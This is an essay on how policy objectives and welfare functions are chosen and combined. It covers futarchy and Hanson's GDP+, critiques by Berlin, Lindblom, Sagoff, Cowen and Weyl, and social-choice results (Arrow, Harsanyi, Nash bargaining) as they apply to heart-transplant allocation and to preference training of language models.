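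In 1994 the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave this division of labour a firmer basis. Suppose courts make rich defendants pay more than poor ones, which shifts 10 from high earners to low earners but wastes 3 by encouraging the wrong precautions. People who foresee this have less reason to earn more, just as they would under an income tax that took the same amount. The government could drop the rule and collect the 10 through the income tax instead, saving the 3 without changing the incentive to work. Kaplow and Shavell concluded that legal rules should aim at efficiency and that governments should redistribute through taxes and benefits. The result relies on simplifying assumptions, for instance about how people's willingness to work responds to the rule, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to redistribute by other means.

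The main objection is that governments seldom pay the compensation. Kaldor thought whether to pay it was a political question on which economists had no special authority. Without compensation, the result is A, and Group 1 gets 12 when it could have had 25 under C. In 1941 Hicks answered that if a society applied the test to many decisions, almost everyone would probably gain in the long run. That is plausible if the losses fall on different people each time.

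But the losses may keep falling on the same people, because a dollar is usually worth more to someone who is poor. Suppose two households, one with an income of $90,000 and the other $12,000, would each give up 1 per cent of their income to have a park nearby. The first would pay $900 and the second $120. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, the park is worth the same to both, but the richer household counts for seven and a half times as much in total willingness to pay. A city that used this total to place its parks would tend to give too much weight to richer households.

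*Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy* defends the economists' tools on different grounds. Critics call them a naive theory of morality, and Hanson replies that "policy conversations don't have to be about morality". People with quite different morals might tolerate total willingness to pay as a proxy if it were part of a bargain, but their support would depend on the terms. Someone who cares most about the poorest group has good reason to accept the bargain if transfers to that group are certain, but little reason if the transfers depend on winning a later vote about taxes. People would still bring their disagreement about values to the tax schedule, where a government must decide how much to redistribute.

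### All-purpose means

A different approach is to look for things that people can use whatever their aims, which John Rawls called primary goods. His list includes basic rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. People who want very different lives can still agree that more of these is better than less. Rawls used the list to judge the position of the worst off, and he gave the basic liberties priority over income. A planner could borrow the list without those rules, maximise the total supply of these goods, and leave people to decide what to do with them. The same reasoning is one of the better defences of GDP, since money is useful for so many things.

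This agreement is closer to a shared proxy than anything in the argument from willingness to pay, because people do want the goods. But each person wants them for themselves, and that doesn't mean they agree that society should maximise the total. A, B and C divide income, an all-purpose good, in three ways, and knowing that everyone wants income doesn't help to choose between them.

Some aims also gain nothing from more resources. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that primary goods are less useful to people whose idea of a good life requires a particular kind of society. For example, a religious community may want every shop in town to close on its holy day. Doubling everyone's income wouldn't help, and might make things worse if it brought more shops and customers. Someone who wants a valley left wild has the same problem. A planner who maximises all-purpose means therefore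 favours people whose aims money can serve, even if the planner has no view about whose aims are better.

People who value the same goods can also disagree about how to combine them, for example when judging whether a policy that raises incomes but restricts a liberty is an improvement. Rawls's priority rule settles this for basic liberties, but only for people who accept the rule.

### The weights inside Hanson's measure

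Hanson acknowledges that GDP+ would contain many choices of this kind. He thinks some of the hardest concern people who enter or leave the population through birth and migration. He suggests, as one possibility, a weight of 10 per cent for any person anywhere, and 50 per cent for allies, possible children, and likely immigrants and emigrants. Suppose a policy costs each of a million citizens 100 dollars and gives 100 dollars each to some number of foreigners. If the measure adds up weighted dollars, the policy passes when more than ten million foreigners benefit, or more than two million if they are allies. With a weight of zero, it never passes. The choice of weight can therefore decide whether the same policy passes, and most of the people affected by that choice can't vote on it.

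To protect rights, the legislature could give violations a large negative weight in the measure, though a big enough gain elsewhere could still outweigh them. Alternatively, the constitution could let courts strike down policies that violate certain rights. Hanson would also let the measure count some actions as good or bad regardless of their results. For things that are hard to quantify, such as the beauty of city centres, he proposes that independent commissions rank cities around the world and that the measure include the median ranking. These options make GDP+ far more flexible than GDP but also give people much more to disagree about.

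A national measure also can't register small decisions, since one stadium has no visible effect on national welfare. Hanson would use the national markets to approve a general policy for stadiums, under which each one might be judged by regional welfare, its own profits or a later cost-benefit calculation. Traders would choose among these by their expected effect on GDP+, so the values would in principle still come from the national measure. In smaller organisations, the people who write each question may have more freedom. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) discusses futarchy in decentralised autonomous organisations, which are online bodies whose members typically make decisions by voting. Traders there might bet on whether a policy would raise trading turnover above a certain figure by a certain date. The paper warns that a few parties might determine the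 values built into such a question, even if the members approve it in a routine vote.

Legislators could also abuse the national measure. If they wanted a particular road, they could add a term that is large when the road exists and zero otherwise, and traders would have to agree that building it raises GDP+. Hanson wants courts to reject such terms and expects the public to find them scandalous. At worst, he says, the system would revert to something like an ordinary democracy. But some governments have to appease groups powerful enough to overthrow them, and he suggests they could do so by raising the welfare weight on outcomes those groups favour, instead of offering cash or local building projects. Any group that understood the offer would have good reason to fight over the definition of welfare.

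## The case that the welfare function is what politics is about

Isaiah Berlin thought that politics exists because people disagree about ends. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), which he first gave as a lecture at Oxford in 1958, he wrote that once people agree about ends, only questions about means remain, and these are technical, "capable of being settled by experts or machines like arguments between engineers or doctors". He thought this would be true even in a society of saintly anarchists who never disagreed about ultimate purposes.

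If Berlin is right, a procedure that starts from an agreed objective assumes that the dispute it was meant to help with is already settled. In the four-option example, economists do the same work whether the government tells them to maximise the sum or the minimum, and the political decision comes before they start.

Hanson can accept most of this, because futarchy separates ends from means as Berlin does, and it doesn't require representatives to agree about ends, since they vote on them. Critics of futarchy therefore have to show that a legislature can't settle values in advance, or that a country loses something when it tries. They tend to treat five claims as one: that parties hold different welfare functions, that people learn what they value only by comparing policies, that vague aims help opponents cooperate, that political positions are judgements rather than wants, and that democracy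 helps hold a country together. These claims need different evidence, and some of them count against cost-benefit analysis much more than against futarchy.

### Parties with different functions

A party that wants A and a party that wants C may agree on every forecast. They may hold different welfare functions, or the first may represent Group 3 and the second Group 1. Either way, neither will accept an objective that picks the other's option.

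They may not even agree on which things are objectives. Charles Lindblom's *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961) gives the example of a tax cut that one official wants for its own sake and another wants only as a means to full employment. Lindblom also doubts that elections settle the matter. People may vote for a candidate whose foreign policy they dislike, and most budget choices never come up in a campaign. Citizens also disagree about how far majority rule should give way when a minority cares much more about the result. Hanson's legislators would therefore start work on GDP+ with very little instruction from voters about the weights.

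Better technical work can reduce some of these conflicts. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that almost every problem an institution hands to a machine-learning system has several objectives, because resources are limited and the institution serves people with different values. But it cites Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, who found that making decisions fairer often barely reduced accuracy in several areas of public policy. In such cases, people with different welfare functions could accept the same system.

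Other conflicts remain however good the system is. The same paper cites a 2016 proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that certain standards of fairness can't all hold at once. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second would reoffend if released. A program flags 50 people in the first group, 40 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80 per cent of the people it flags would reoffend, and it catches 80 per cent of those who would. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who wouldn't reoffend, or 20 per cent, and only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5 per cent. Unless its predictions become perfect, the program can't equalise the rate of wrongful flags without making one of the other two rates unequal, so somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

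Berlin also saw this kind of conflict within a single person. He argued that someone who gives up liberty for equality has still lost liberty, even if the exchange was worth making. When two such principles clash, one has to yield, but "not always for reasons which can be clearly stated". A welfare weight would be a clearly stated reason, so if Berlin is right, some people can still make choices but have no welfare function to bring to the negotiation.

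### Finding out what one values by choosing

Lindblom thought that officials were usually in that position. In his earlier essay, *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), he describes an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. By the textbook method, the administrator would list every relevant value, such as full employment, business profits and the protection of small savings, work out how much of one is worth giving up for more of another, and then compare all the possible policies. A real administrator is more likely to try to keep prices level, consider one or two other goals, and ignore the rest for the time being.

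The 1961 paper also argues that people work out what they value as they choose. A person buying a car compares particular cars, rather than first deciding how much speed is worth how much comfort and then looking for the car that maximises the total. They may notice that they care about looks only when they see a handsome car. Lindblom says that officials, similarly, find it very hard to say how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment until they have particular policies in front of them. When they choose, they define a small part of a welfare function and maximise it at the same time.

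Suppose an official accepts a policy that lowers unemployment by 1 point and raises inflation by 2, but rejects one that lowers unemployment by 1 point and raises inflation by 3. The official has treated a point of unemployment as worth between 2 and 3 points of inflation. Hanson's formula for monetary policy needs an exact figure for every future quarter, including quarters when inflation is already at 12 per cent and the official might choose differently.

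The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz proposed letting people judge afterwards whether each policy had raised general welfare, without a formula, and warned that a legislature might define GDP+ badly. In a debate with him, Hanson answered that case-by-case judgements contain errors too. He compares the problem to drawing a curve through scattered data. The curve should follow the points closely if they are accurate, but if they contain large errors, a simple curve will usually be nearer the truth, because a complicated one follows the errors as well.

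A government's past decisions might imply that it will pay £20,000 to save a year of life through asthma care and £90,000 to save one through crash barriers. If the difference is a mistake, moving £90,000 from barriers to asthma care loses one year of life and gains four and a half. Stating a single value for a year of life would have exposed the mistake. But the government may believe that it owes more to people hurt on roads it built, and if so, it would be ignoring something it cares about by using a single value.

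The analogy works only if there is a true curve for the judgements to miss. Lindblom thought that people partly make up their values as they go, and expected policy choices to change objectives about as much as objectives change policy choices. Hanson's legislature could allow for some of this, since it would amend GDP+ by arguing over real and hypothetical cases, which is much closer to what Lindblom's car buyer does than to what the textbook administrator does. But the car buyer settles only one purchase, while a new weight in GDP+ would affect every later decision, including many that nobody considered when voting for it.

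Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, go further than Lindblom. They call social problems "wicked", meaning partly that nobody can describe them definitively. A city that treats street crime as a shortage of police will compare patrol schedules, while one that treats it as a shortage of jobs will compare training schemes, so the two will have almost no options in common. Rittel and Webber add that a pluralistic society has "nothing like the undisputable public good", so it makes no sense to talk about optimal solutions without severe qualifications. Gaertner (2017), in *Wickedness in social choice*, draws from their work the point that people can call solutions to such problems better or worse, but not definitive.

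Option A can be better than option D even if no option is the best. An optimising procedure comes with severe qualifications, namely a fixed list of options and a fixed objective. Given those, the optimum exists and a computer can find it. But people who reject the list or the objective have no particular reason to care what the computer finds.

Lindblom's essay also recommended making small changes and correcting them as problems appear. In *Incrementalism*, Jonathan Bendor separates this recommendation from the essay's criticism of the textbook method and judges that the criticism has held up well. Lindblom was criticising the attempt to settle all of one's values in advance, so a government could accept his criticism and still use a rough objective that it expects to revise.

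### Agreement without a stated aim

People who disagree about ends can often agree on a policy. Lindblom observes that a group of officials may all support a sales tax for different reasons. According to *"Muddling Through"?*, the University of Utah's summary of his 1959 essay, the usual test of a good policy is that analysts agree on it, even if they don't agree that it is the best means to a shared objective. Lindblom thought that also demanding agreement on the objective could endanger political stability, since "democracies cannot be fussy about the terms on which their citizens reach agreement".

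An optimising program needs a stated objective. Coyle and Weller (2020) warn in *"Explaining" Machine Learning Reveals Policy Challenges* that stating it may expose trade-offs that were previously implicit. Diane Coyle's Brookings article, *The Tensions Between Explainable AI and Good Public Policy* (2020), develops the point with the example of emergency loans to businesses during the pandemic. Ministers could agree on who was eligible without deciding whether the aim was to save jobs or to recover the money, but somebody would have to specify the aim before a program could choose the recipients.

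Suppose there is £1 million left and two eligible firms each need all of it. The first employs 200 people and has a 50 per cent chance of repaying. The second employs 40 and has a 95 per cent chance. Lending to the first saves 160 more jobs and loses £450,000 more on average. A minister who thinks a saved job is worth more than about £2,800 of public money should choose the first firm, and one who thinks it is worth less should choose the second. The ministers could write the eligibility rules without discovering this disagreement.

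But money does run out, and someone must still be turned down. A loan officer may choose between the firms, or the money may go to those that applied first. Coyle's other example, sentencing, has the same difficulty. Supporters of retribution and of rehabilitation can agree on sentencing guidelines, but a judge who uses the discretion the guidelines allow will probably lean one way or the other. Vagueness helped the legislators agree by leaving part of the decision to people the public can't easily watch.

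Coyle's main case also seems to support stating aims early. When Britain cancelled school examinations in 2020, teachers submitted estimated grades and ranked their pupils, and an algorithm then adjusted the grades. It put most weight on matching each school's results from earlier years, so a brilliant pupil at a school where nobody had recently earned an A could lose one. The algorithm left out small classes, so many pupils at expensive private schools avoided the adjustment. After several days of uproar, the government went back to the teachers' grades. It had aimed to prevent grade inflation at each school, which conflicted with being fair to individuals. Coyle notes that the government hadn't stated this aim publicly beforehand, and that statisticians might have warned it if it had.

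Some scholars welcome this kind of exposure. Coyle cites a model in which algorithmic bail decisions would cut the American prison population by 40 per cent without increasing reoffending, though the algorithm might also deny bail to a higher proportion of people from minorities. A government could require equal bail rates across groups, and the algorithm might still do better than judges. Coyle grants that such openness could eventually be healthy but doubts it would resolve the political conflict, especially among people who already distrust the police and the courts.

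Her argument applies to optimisation, not to computers in general. A program can check whether a firm meets agreed criteria without having an objective, and in fraud detection or medical diagnosis the people on both sides want the same thing. Language models are a harder case because they can apply a vague guideline much as an official would. But then their developers' training has implicitly settled the trade-off, as Halpern and colleagues describe, and the ministers again rely on a choice they can't see.

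### Judgements about what is right

Mark Sagoff (2000), in *At the Monument to General Meade*, objects to treating political opinions as wants. He describes a seminar he taught at Gettysburg College, near the Civil War battlefield. The National Park Service had proposed a $40 million visitor centre, with a food court for 500 people, close to where Lincoln gave the Gettysburg Address. To provoke the students, Sagoff argued that the battlefield was worth whatever people would pay to use it. He said the government should therefore auction it, perhaps to Disney, since Dolly Parton's theme park drew more visitors than the battlefield did.

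A student protested that the Park Service ought to honour the soldiers. Sagoff replied that economists could take account of her view through contingent valuation, a survey that asks people what they would pay for a policy, including one they support on moral grounds. She answered that she had said what society ought to do and had implied nothing about what would make her better off.

Suppose she would pay $50 to keep the food court away and a tourist would pay $80 to have it. The survey method recommends building it. If she inherits some money and would now pay $100, the method recommends leaving the field alone, although nobody has learned anything about what the country owes the soldiers. A court that decided guilt by asking what the jurors would pay for each verdict would make the same mistake.

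This is a powerful objection to total willingness to pay. It also counts against Merkle's proposal to add up citizens' reports of how well their lives have gone, because the student's belief would affect the total only if the food court made her rate her year lower. It has much less force against a measure that a legislature defines. Representatives who share her view can argue that it is correct, then vote for a term in GDP+ that protects battlefields or for a law that removes them from the options.

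As with rights, a big enough gain elsewhere could outweigh a term in GDP+. The student might well reject that, and would probably prefer the law. But she also accepted that the park must provide some services for visitors, as long as they didn't detract from what the soldiers had done, so someone has to decide how many car parks are too many. The Park Service eventually scaled back its plan and agreed to restore part of the ground to its 1863 appearance, which was also a judgement of degree.

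### What democracy does besides choosing policies

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that futarchy could succeed on more than a very partial basis. In *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007), he emphasises democracy's expressive function and its ability to maintain "public morale and cohesion" more than its ability to find the best policies. He adds that values and beliefs can't be separated as easily as Hanson supposes. How far they can be separated is partly a question about what voting procedures can do.

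Hanson has some sympathy with the premise. Replying to Weyl, another critic, he describes the politics chapter of his book *The Elephant in the Brain*, which compares the theory that people take part in politics to change policy with the theory that they do it to show loyalty to their allies. If loyalty is a large part of their motive, people might miss ordinary politics even if futarchy gave them better policies.

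One response is to include cohesion in GDP+, perhaps by surveying people's trust in one another. That would help to detect policies that divide the country, but not harm done by futarchy itself. In the earlier example, traders expected GDP+ to be 0.64 under the new policy and 0.61 under the status quo. If living under futarchy damages morale enough to lower both figures by 0.05, to 0.59 and 0.56, the gap is still 0.03. The markets would still favour the new policy, and the damage would never affect a decision unless somebody proposed abolishing futarchy and traders could price that too.

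Cowen's claim is a prediction, though, and he makes it in a sentence or two without evidence. Voters under futarchy would still have elections, parties and campaigns, and could fight over how to measure welfare. It is hard to guess whether that would satisfy them as much as fighting over policies. A country that tried futarchy on a small scale might learn more about this than it could from either economist's arguments.

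### Blind spots and who can correct them

E. Glen Weyl, an economist who designs markets and voting systems, makes a broader complaint in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019). He describes experts who start from abstract goals about human welfare, derive measurable targets from them, and optimise. They invite the public to judge the final results but otherwise to contribute only through formal channels such as votes, bets and "likes". Futarchy fits that description fairly well.

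Weyl argues that every formal system leaves out something important, because a model that included everything would be useless. The people who design these systems also come from a narrow part of society, so they tend to leave out what people like them never encounter. If outsiders can object only to the results, nobody corrects the system until it has done harm. He points out that experts don't rely only on votes and prices to communicate with one another. They write papers and argue in seminars, which suggests they know how much the formal channels miss.

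One of Weyl's examples is the software that assigns children to schools. Economists design it to be fair within a school district. Weyl thinks this makes the result look objective and shuts down arguments about segregation, busing and taxes, which may matter more for fairness than anything the software can change. A better welfare function wouldn't correct this mistake, because the list of options it ranks would still leave those issues out.

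He therefore wants designers to balance three aims. Optimality is how well a system performs according to its own model, fidelity is how closely that model fits the world, and legibility is how easily people outside the profession can understand, criticise and alter the system. He applies the same reasoning to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue good goals. If a small community can never formalise everything that matters, he argues, it can't solve the problem by writing a better objective. He compares trying to do so to asking how to make a brilliant dictator kind, and would rather build institutions that prevent any AI from holding so much power.

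Scott Alexander (2021), in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, replies that formal rules are restrictive on purpose. When American politicians use their judgement to draw electoral districts, they tend to produce strange shapes that favour their own party. A short algorithm that divides a state into compact shapes may also favour one party slightly, but it can't do so nearly as precisely, and anyone can inspect it. Elections also follow a formal rule, since officials count votes rather than judge which side has the better people. Alexander also cites research on diagnosing psychosis, in which a simple formula did better than doctors, and usually better than doctors who were given the formula.

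The research on diagnosis is good evidence about prediction, but doctors and patients already agree on the aim, which is a correct diagnosis. The research therefore doesn't help a university decide whether to admit students by exam results or by some other standard. The example of districts is more relevant. A crude rule that nobody can manipulate may be better than a subtle one that the governing party applies, which is a reason to prefer a formula even when its aim is debatable.

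In his answer to Alexander, *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl says he has nothing against formal mechanisms, which he has spent his career designing. He objects to designers who won't justify them in terms that people who think differently can accept. His position and Alexander's are closer than they sound, since Alexander's short, public algorithm would do well on legibility. Hanson complains that Weyl has attributed views to him that he doesn't hold, and says he wants to test new institutions in small trials before larger ones. Small trials would limit the damage from a blind spot, provided the people running them look at more than the measure they are trying to raise.

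In ordinary politics, no one person considers every value, but somebody eventually speaks for many of them. Lindblom imagines a president who plans new highways for defence, traffic and economic development, and ignores everything else. Toll-road authorities and the states then speak up in Congress, and years later churches notice that people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to get them back. Alexander's account of the real interstate highways is less comforting. He writes that when protesters stopped a road, the government moved it to an area with less political influence. That process implicitly assigned welfare weights too, with the smallest going to people who couldn't protest effectively.

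A written objective would at least let those people see their weight. But Weyl's three aims conflict here. A legislature could answer Sagoff's student with a term for battlefields, Cowen with a term for trust, and the neighbours of the new road with a larger welfare weight. Each addition might improve the fidelity of GDP+ but would make it harder for an outsider to work out why a policy won. Plain GDP is easy to understand but leaves out a great deal. A version with two hundred terms might leave out much less, though hardly anyone except the traders and the civil service could challenge it.

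### Choosing an objective that isn't neutral

Even if the critics are right that no welfare function is neutral between people who disagree about values, doing without a written one isn't neutral either. A legislature that reaches B through debate, without a formula, still acts as if it had some degree of inequality aversion, and Group 3 bears the loss. If the legislature can't agree, the country stays with D, which is worse for every group than A. Someone who opposes all explicit objectives therefore has to argue that unwritten ones produce better decisions or are easier to challenge, and the case of the highways suggests that this isn't always true.

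People already live under many rules that aren't neutral, such as tax schedules and speed limits, and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued that they need common rules partly because they disagree. An enacted welfare function could be another such rule. Its supporters would still owe a political justification to everyone who voted against it, because they couldn't honestly call the choice technical.

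## The case for combining rival welfare functions by a fair rule

An enacted welfare function would be easier to justify to the people who voted against it if their own functions had helped to determine it. Some economists and computer scientists therefore treat disagreement about objectives as another aggregation problem, in which a rule combines people's welfare functions into a single objective. Everyone would have to accept the rule, but they would not have to agree on whether the sum or the minimum is correct.

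### What rankings can't settle

In 1951 Arrow considered rules that rank options for a group using only its members' rankings. He wanted a rule to work whatever those rankings were, and to produce a consistent group ranking, so that a group that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. The rule should obey the Pareto principle. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. No one person's ranking should always prevail. Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions when there are three or more options.

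Comparing options in pairs by majority vote can produce inconsistent group preferences. Suppose three people rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

Scoring rules avoid circles but break independence. The Borda rule gives an option one point each time somebody ranks it above another option. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five people prefer blue. Removing green, which everyone ranks below red, would make blue win by 3 to 2.

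*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem and a related theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to training AI on human feedback. Sen proved that a rule that works for any preferences and obeys the Pareto principle can give at most one person the final say over their own private affairs. The conflict arises because people also have preferences about each other's private lives.

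Arrow's theorem is less damaging when people's views differ along a single dimension. In the four-option example, as inequality aversion rises from zero, a person's ranking of the three reforms goes from A-B-C to B-A-C, then B-C-A, then C-B-A, so B is never last. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting can't produce cycles when preferences follow this pattern, and that the median voter's first choice wins. A dispute only about inequality aversion could therefore have a clear majority winner. If people also disagree about whether to count foreigners or future generations, their views no longer fall along one dimension, and cycles become possible again.

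The other solution is to use more information than rankings provide. If everyone's scores are on a common scale, a planner can add them up. The totals are consistent and respect unanimous preferences, and removing one option doesn't change the others' totals. But Sen showed in 1970 that knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't help if those strengths can't be compared between people.

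### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 Harsanyi proved that, under three conditions, society's score for an outcome must be a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant. The first condition is that each person chooses consistently between gambles, so that a number, their utility, represents how much they want each outcome, and they pick the gamble with the highest expected utility. The second is that society chooses consistently in the same sense, picking the gamble with the highest expected score. The third is that whenever everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is too. This theorem is separate from Harsanyi's argument about people who don't know their place in society.

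In outline, the proof starts from the last condition, which means that society's score can depend only on people's utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each person the average of their two utilities, and gives society the average of its two scores. The function that takes people's utilities to society's score therefore always turns averages into averages, so it has to be a weighted sum.

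If the holders of rival welfare functions treat their scores as utilities, the combined objective is

combined score = a × (sum) + b × (product) + c × (minimum)

and the remaining dispute is about a, b and c. The theorem doesn't settle them. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten leaves their choices between gambles unchanged, so nothing they choose can reveal the right scale. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until somebody fixes the scale. The theorem also assumes that people agree on the probabilities, so it doesn't cover groups whose beliefs differ as well as their values.

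In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to one of the conditions, that society must choose consistently between gambles. If two patients equally need the only available kidney, an equally weighted sum of their welfare gives the same score to choosing one of them outright as to tossing a coin. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance.

### Three voters and four options

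Suppose three voters rank A, B, C and the status quo, D, one by the sum, one by the product and one by the minimum. In pairwise majority votes, B beats each of A and C by two votes to one and beats D unanimously.

A planner can average voters' scores after rescaling each voter's function so that the voter's favourite option gets 1, the least favourite gets 0, and the others get proportionate scores in between. For example, the sums range from 100 under C to 132 under A, so B's sum of 114 becomes 14/32, or 0.44.

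| Option | Sum voter | Product voter | Minimum voter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.5449 |
| B | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.6935 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.5445 |
| D (status quo) | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0938 |

B wins again, and it also wins under Nash bargaining, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Each voter can insist on the status quo, D, and the rule picks the option with the largest product of the voters' gains over D. (The product voter's own function instead multiplies the groups' incomes.) The sum voter gains 23 under A and 5 under B but loses 9 under C, and so refuses C. The product of the three voters' gains under A is 29 per cent of the product under B.

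The agreement on B is encouraging, because the voters started with three different favourites and the three rules are quite different, but it ends if a court strikes B down. The majority then chooses C. Nash bargaining gives A, since the sum voter still refuses C. The average gives A by a margin of 0.0004 if the planner keeps the old scores, but C by 0.667 to 0.654 if the planner rescales them without B. Neither A nor C has changed, but rescaling gives C the product voter's top score, which B held before, and this widens the gap between C and A on that voter's scale.

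Adding an option can do more harm. Suppose B is still available and an official who favours A proposes option E, with incomes of 0, 30 and 90. E is the same as A except that Group 1 gets nothing, so all three voters prefer A to E. But E's product and minimum are both zero, which stretches the scales of the product and minimum voters and shrinks their objections to A. The averages become 0.758 for A and 0.746 for B, so A wins. Majority comparison and Nash bargaining still choose B.

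Without rescaling, the result depends on how people write their functions down. If the planner adds the raw scores, the products are so large that the product voter decides the result, and B wins. If that voter instead submits the sum of logarithms, which ranks the options identically, their scores are all close to 10 and hardly affect the result, so A wins. Rescaling to a range of 0 to 1 prevents this, but it is still a decision about how much each voter counts. On that scale, A wins if the sum voter has about 1.8 times the weight of each of the others, and C wins if the minimum voter has about 2.3 times the weight.

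*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists which rules are unaffected by this kind of rescaling. Nash bargaining is unaffected because multiplying one voter's scores by ten multiplies every option's product of gains by ten, so the options' ranking stays the same. Rescaling can change the result if the rule adds up the scores or maximises the lowest one.

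Nash bargaining depends on the status quo. If Group 3 had 76 under D instead of 70, the total under D would be 115, and the sum voter would refuse B as well as C, leaving only A. The rule gives most power to whoever loses least if talks fail, which is strange for a rule meant to decide what is fair. Nash's theory also lets the bargainers agree on a lottery. With the original D, a lottery with roughly a 30 per cent chance of A and a 70 per cent chance of B would do better by this rule than B for certain.

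### Averaging people's weights for heart transplants

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, October 2026) applies most of this procedure to the allocation of donor hearts, which the United States is reviewing. When officials designed a scoring system for lungs, they asked people which attributes of a patient should matter more. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked what the system as a whole should achieve, and used a computer to work out which patients to favour.

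Participants compared pairs of hypothetical results on six measures. In one comparison, the second system had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than the first, but gave 55 fewer transplants to people from disadvantaged communities. Participants chose a system or said it was too close to call, and an algorithm used each answer to narrow down the weights they might be putting on the six measures. The researchers recruited through academic communities, and 26 people finished, after about 40 comparisons each. The average weights were:

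| Measure | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplants for biologically hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance the heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 |

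The participants disagreed so much about hard-to-match patients that the standard deviation of the weights they gave them was larger than the average. Still, each participant's weights described that person fairly well, predicting 76 per cent of their answers to ten further comparisons, or 80 per cent excluding the comparisons they found too close to call.

The researchers then trained an allocation policy to maximise the averaged objective and simulated it on records from April to December 2019. The current policy achieved 66 per cent of the score possible with perfect foresight, and the new policy achieved 95 per cent. Years of life gained per donor rose from 4.5 to 10.1, and the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients rose from 59 to 66 per cent.

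Most of that improvement depends little on how the researchers combined people's values. The new policy beats the current one on every measure except distance, so nearly any participant's weights would favour it. A simpler policy, which gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years, reached 92 per cent. It did slightly better than the new policy on years of life and worse for both disadvantaged groups. The weights matter for choosing between these two policies, whose scores differ by 3 percentage points.

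Averaging the weights amounts to maximising the sum of the participants' utilities, which, according to an appendix, requires a common scale. The researchers could set that scale by making either each person's six weights or the squares of those weights add up to 1. Suppose one participant cares only about years of life and another cares equally about all six measures. If each person's weights add up to 1, years of life get 58 per cent of the total weight. If the squares add up to 1 instead, the second person's weights are 0.41 each and add up to 2.45, which gives that person far more influence, and years of life get only 41 per cent of the total. A participant told that everyone's views counted equally would probably not guess that the researchers had this choice.

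### Letting users pick the rule

Other systems compare several aggregation rules instead of fixing one in advance. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) describes a framework for decisions that affect several parties, such as a lender and its applicants. Each party scores every combination of action and outcome from 0 to 1. A program predicts the outcomes and calculates each party's expected score for each action. It then tests several "compromise functions" from economics and game theory, and recommends the one that does best on measures users choose and weight. In two case studies, the framework did better on several of these measures than systems that only predict outcomes.

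Vineis and colleagues say that restricting scores to a range of 0 to 1 involves no loss of generality. That is true for one party choosing alone, since rescaling doesn't change the party's ranking, but not for a compromise between parties, as option E showed. Someone also has to choose the users' measures, so choosing the compromise function by how well it does on them moves the disagreement to the measures.

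In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) let the user choose the rule for combining competing priorities. A health worker might ask a system to prioritise both people on low incomes and older people, who may be largely different groups. A language model writes many candidate objectives for allocating the programme's resources, and another component scores how well each objective serves each request. The user then chooses whether to maximise the sum, the product or the minimum of those scores. An earlier system left the final selection to the language model, which sometimes picked objectives that were worse for both groups than others on its list. An explicit rule is an improvement here, even if people would argue about which one to use.

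### What preference training adds up

The usual way of training language models fits one score to everybody's comparisons, and in doing so it also applies an aggregation rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with enough data and a separate score for each answer, this method ranks answers by a version of the Borda rule, under which an answer does well if people tend to prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. The method therefore favours answers that few people strongly object to over ones that a narrow majority likes best.

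Like Borda, it can also give a different result when a near-copy of an option is added. Suppose the colour example included navy, which everyone ranks just below blue. Blue would then beat red by 11 points to 9, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this could easily happen by accident. Real training must also use one formula to score every answer. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that the fitted score can then rank an answer below one that everybody liked less, which violates the Pareto principle.

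Developers could use other rules. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) matches training losses (the formulas that penalise a model's errors) to voting rules, and works out which of the usual conditions each one meets. Developers would then at least know which rule a model had learned from.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Suppose 60 per cent of users slightly prefer one answer, by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 40 per cent prefer another by 0.9. The second answer's average utility is 0.3 higher, but it loses the comparison 60 to 40 if people always choose the answer they like better. In practice, people choose a little randomly and make more mistakes when they care less, which gives researchers some information about intensity, but not enough to recover the average.

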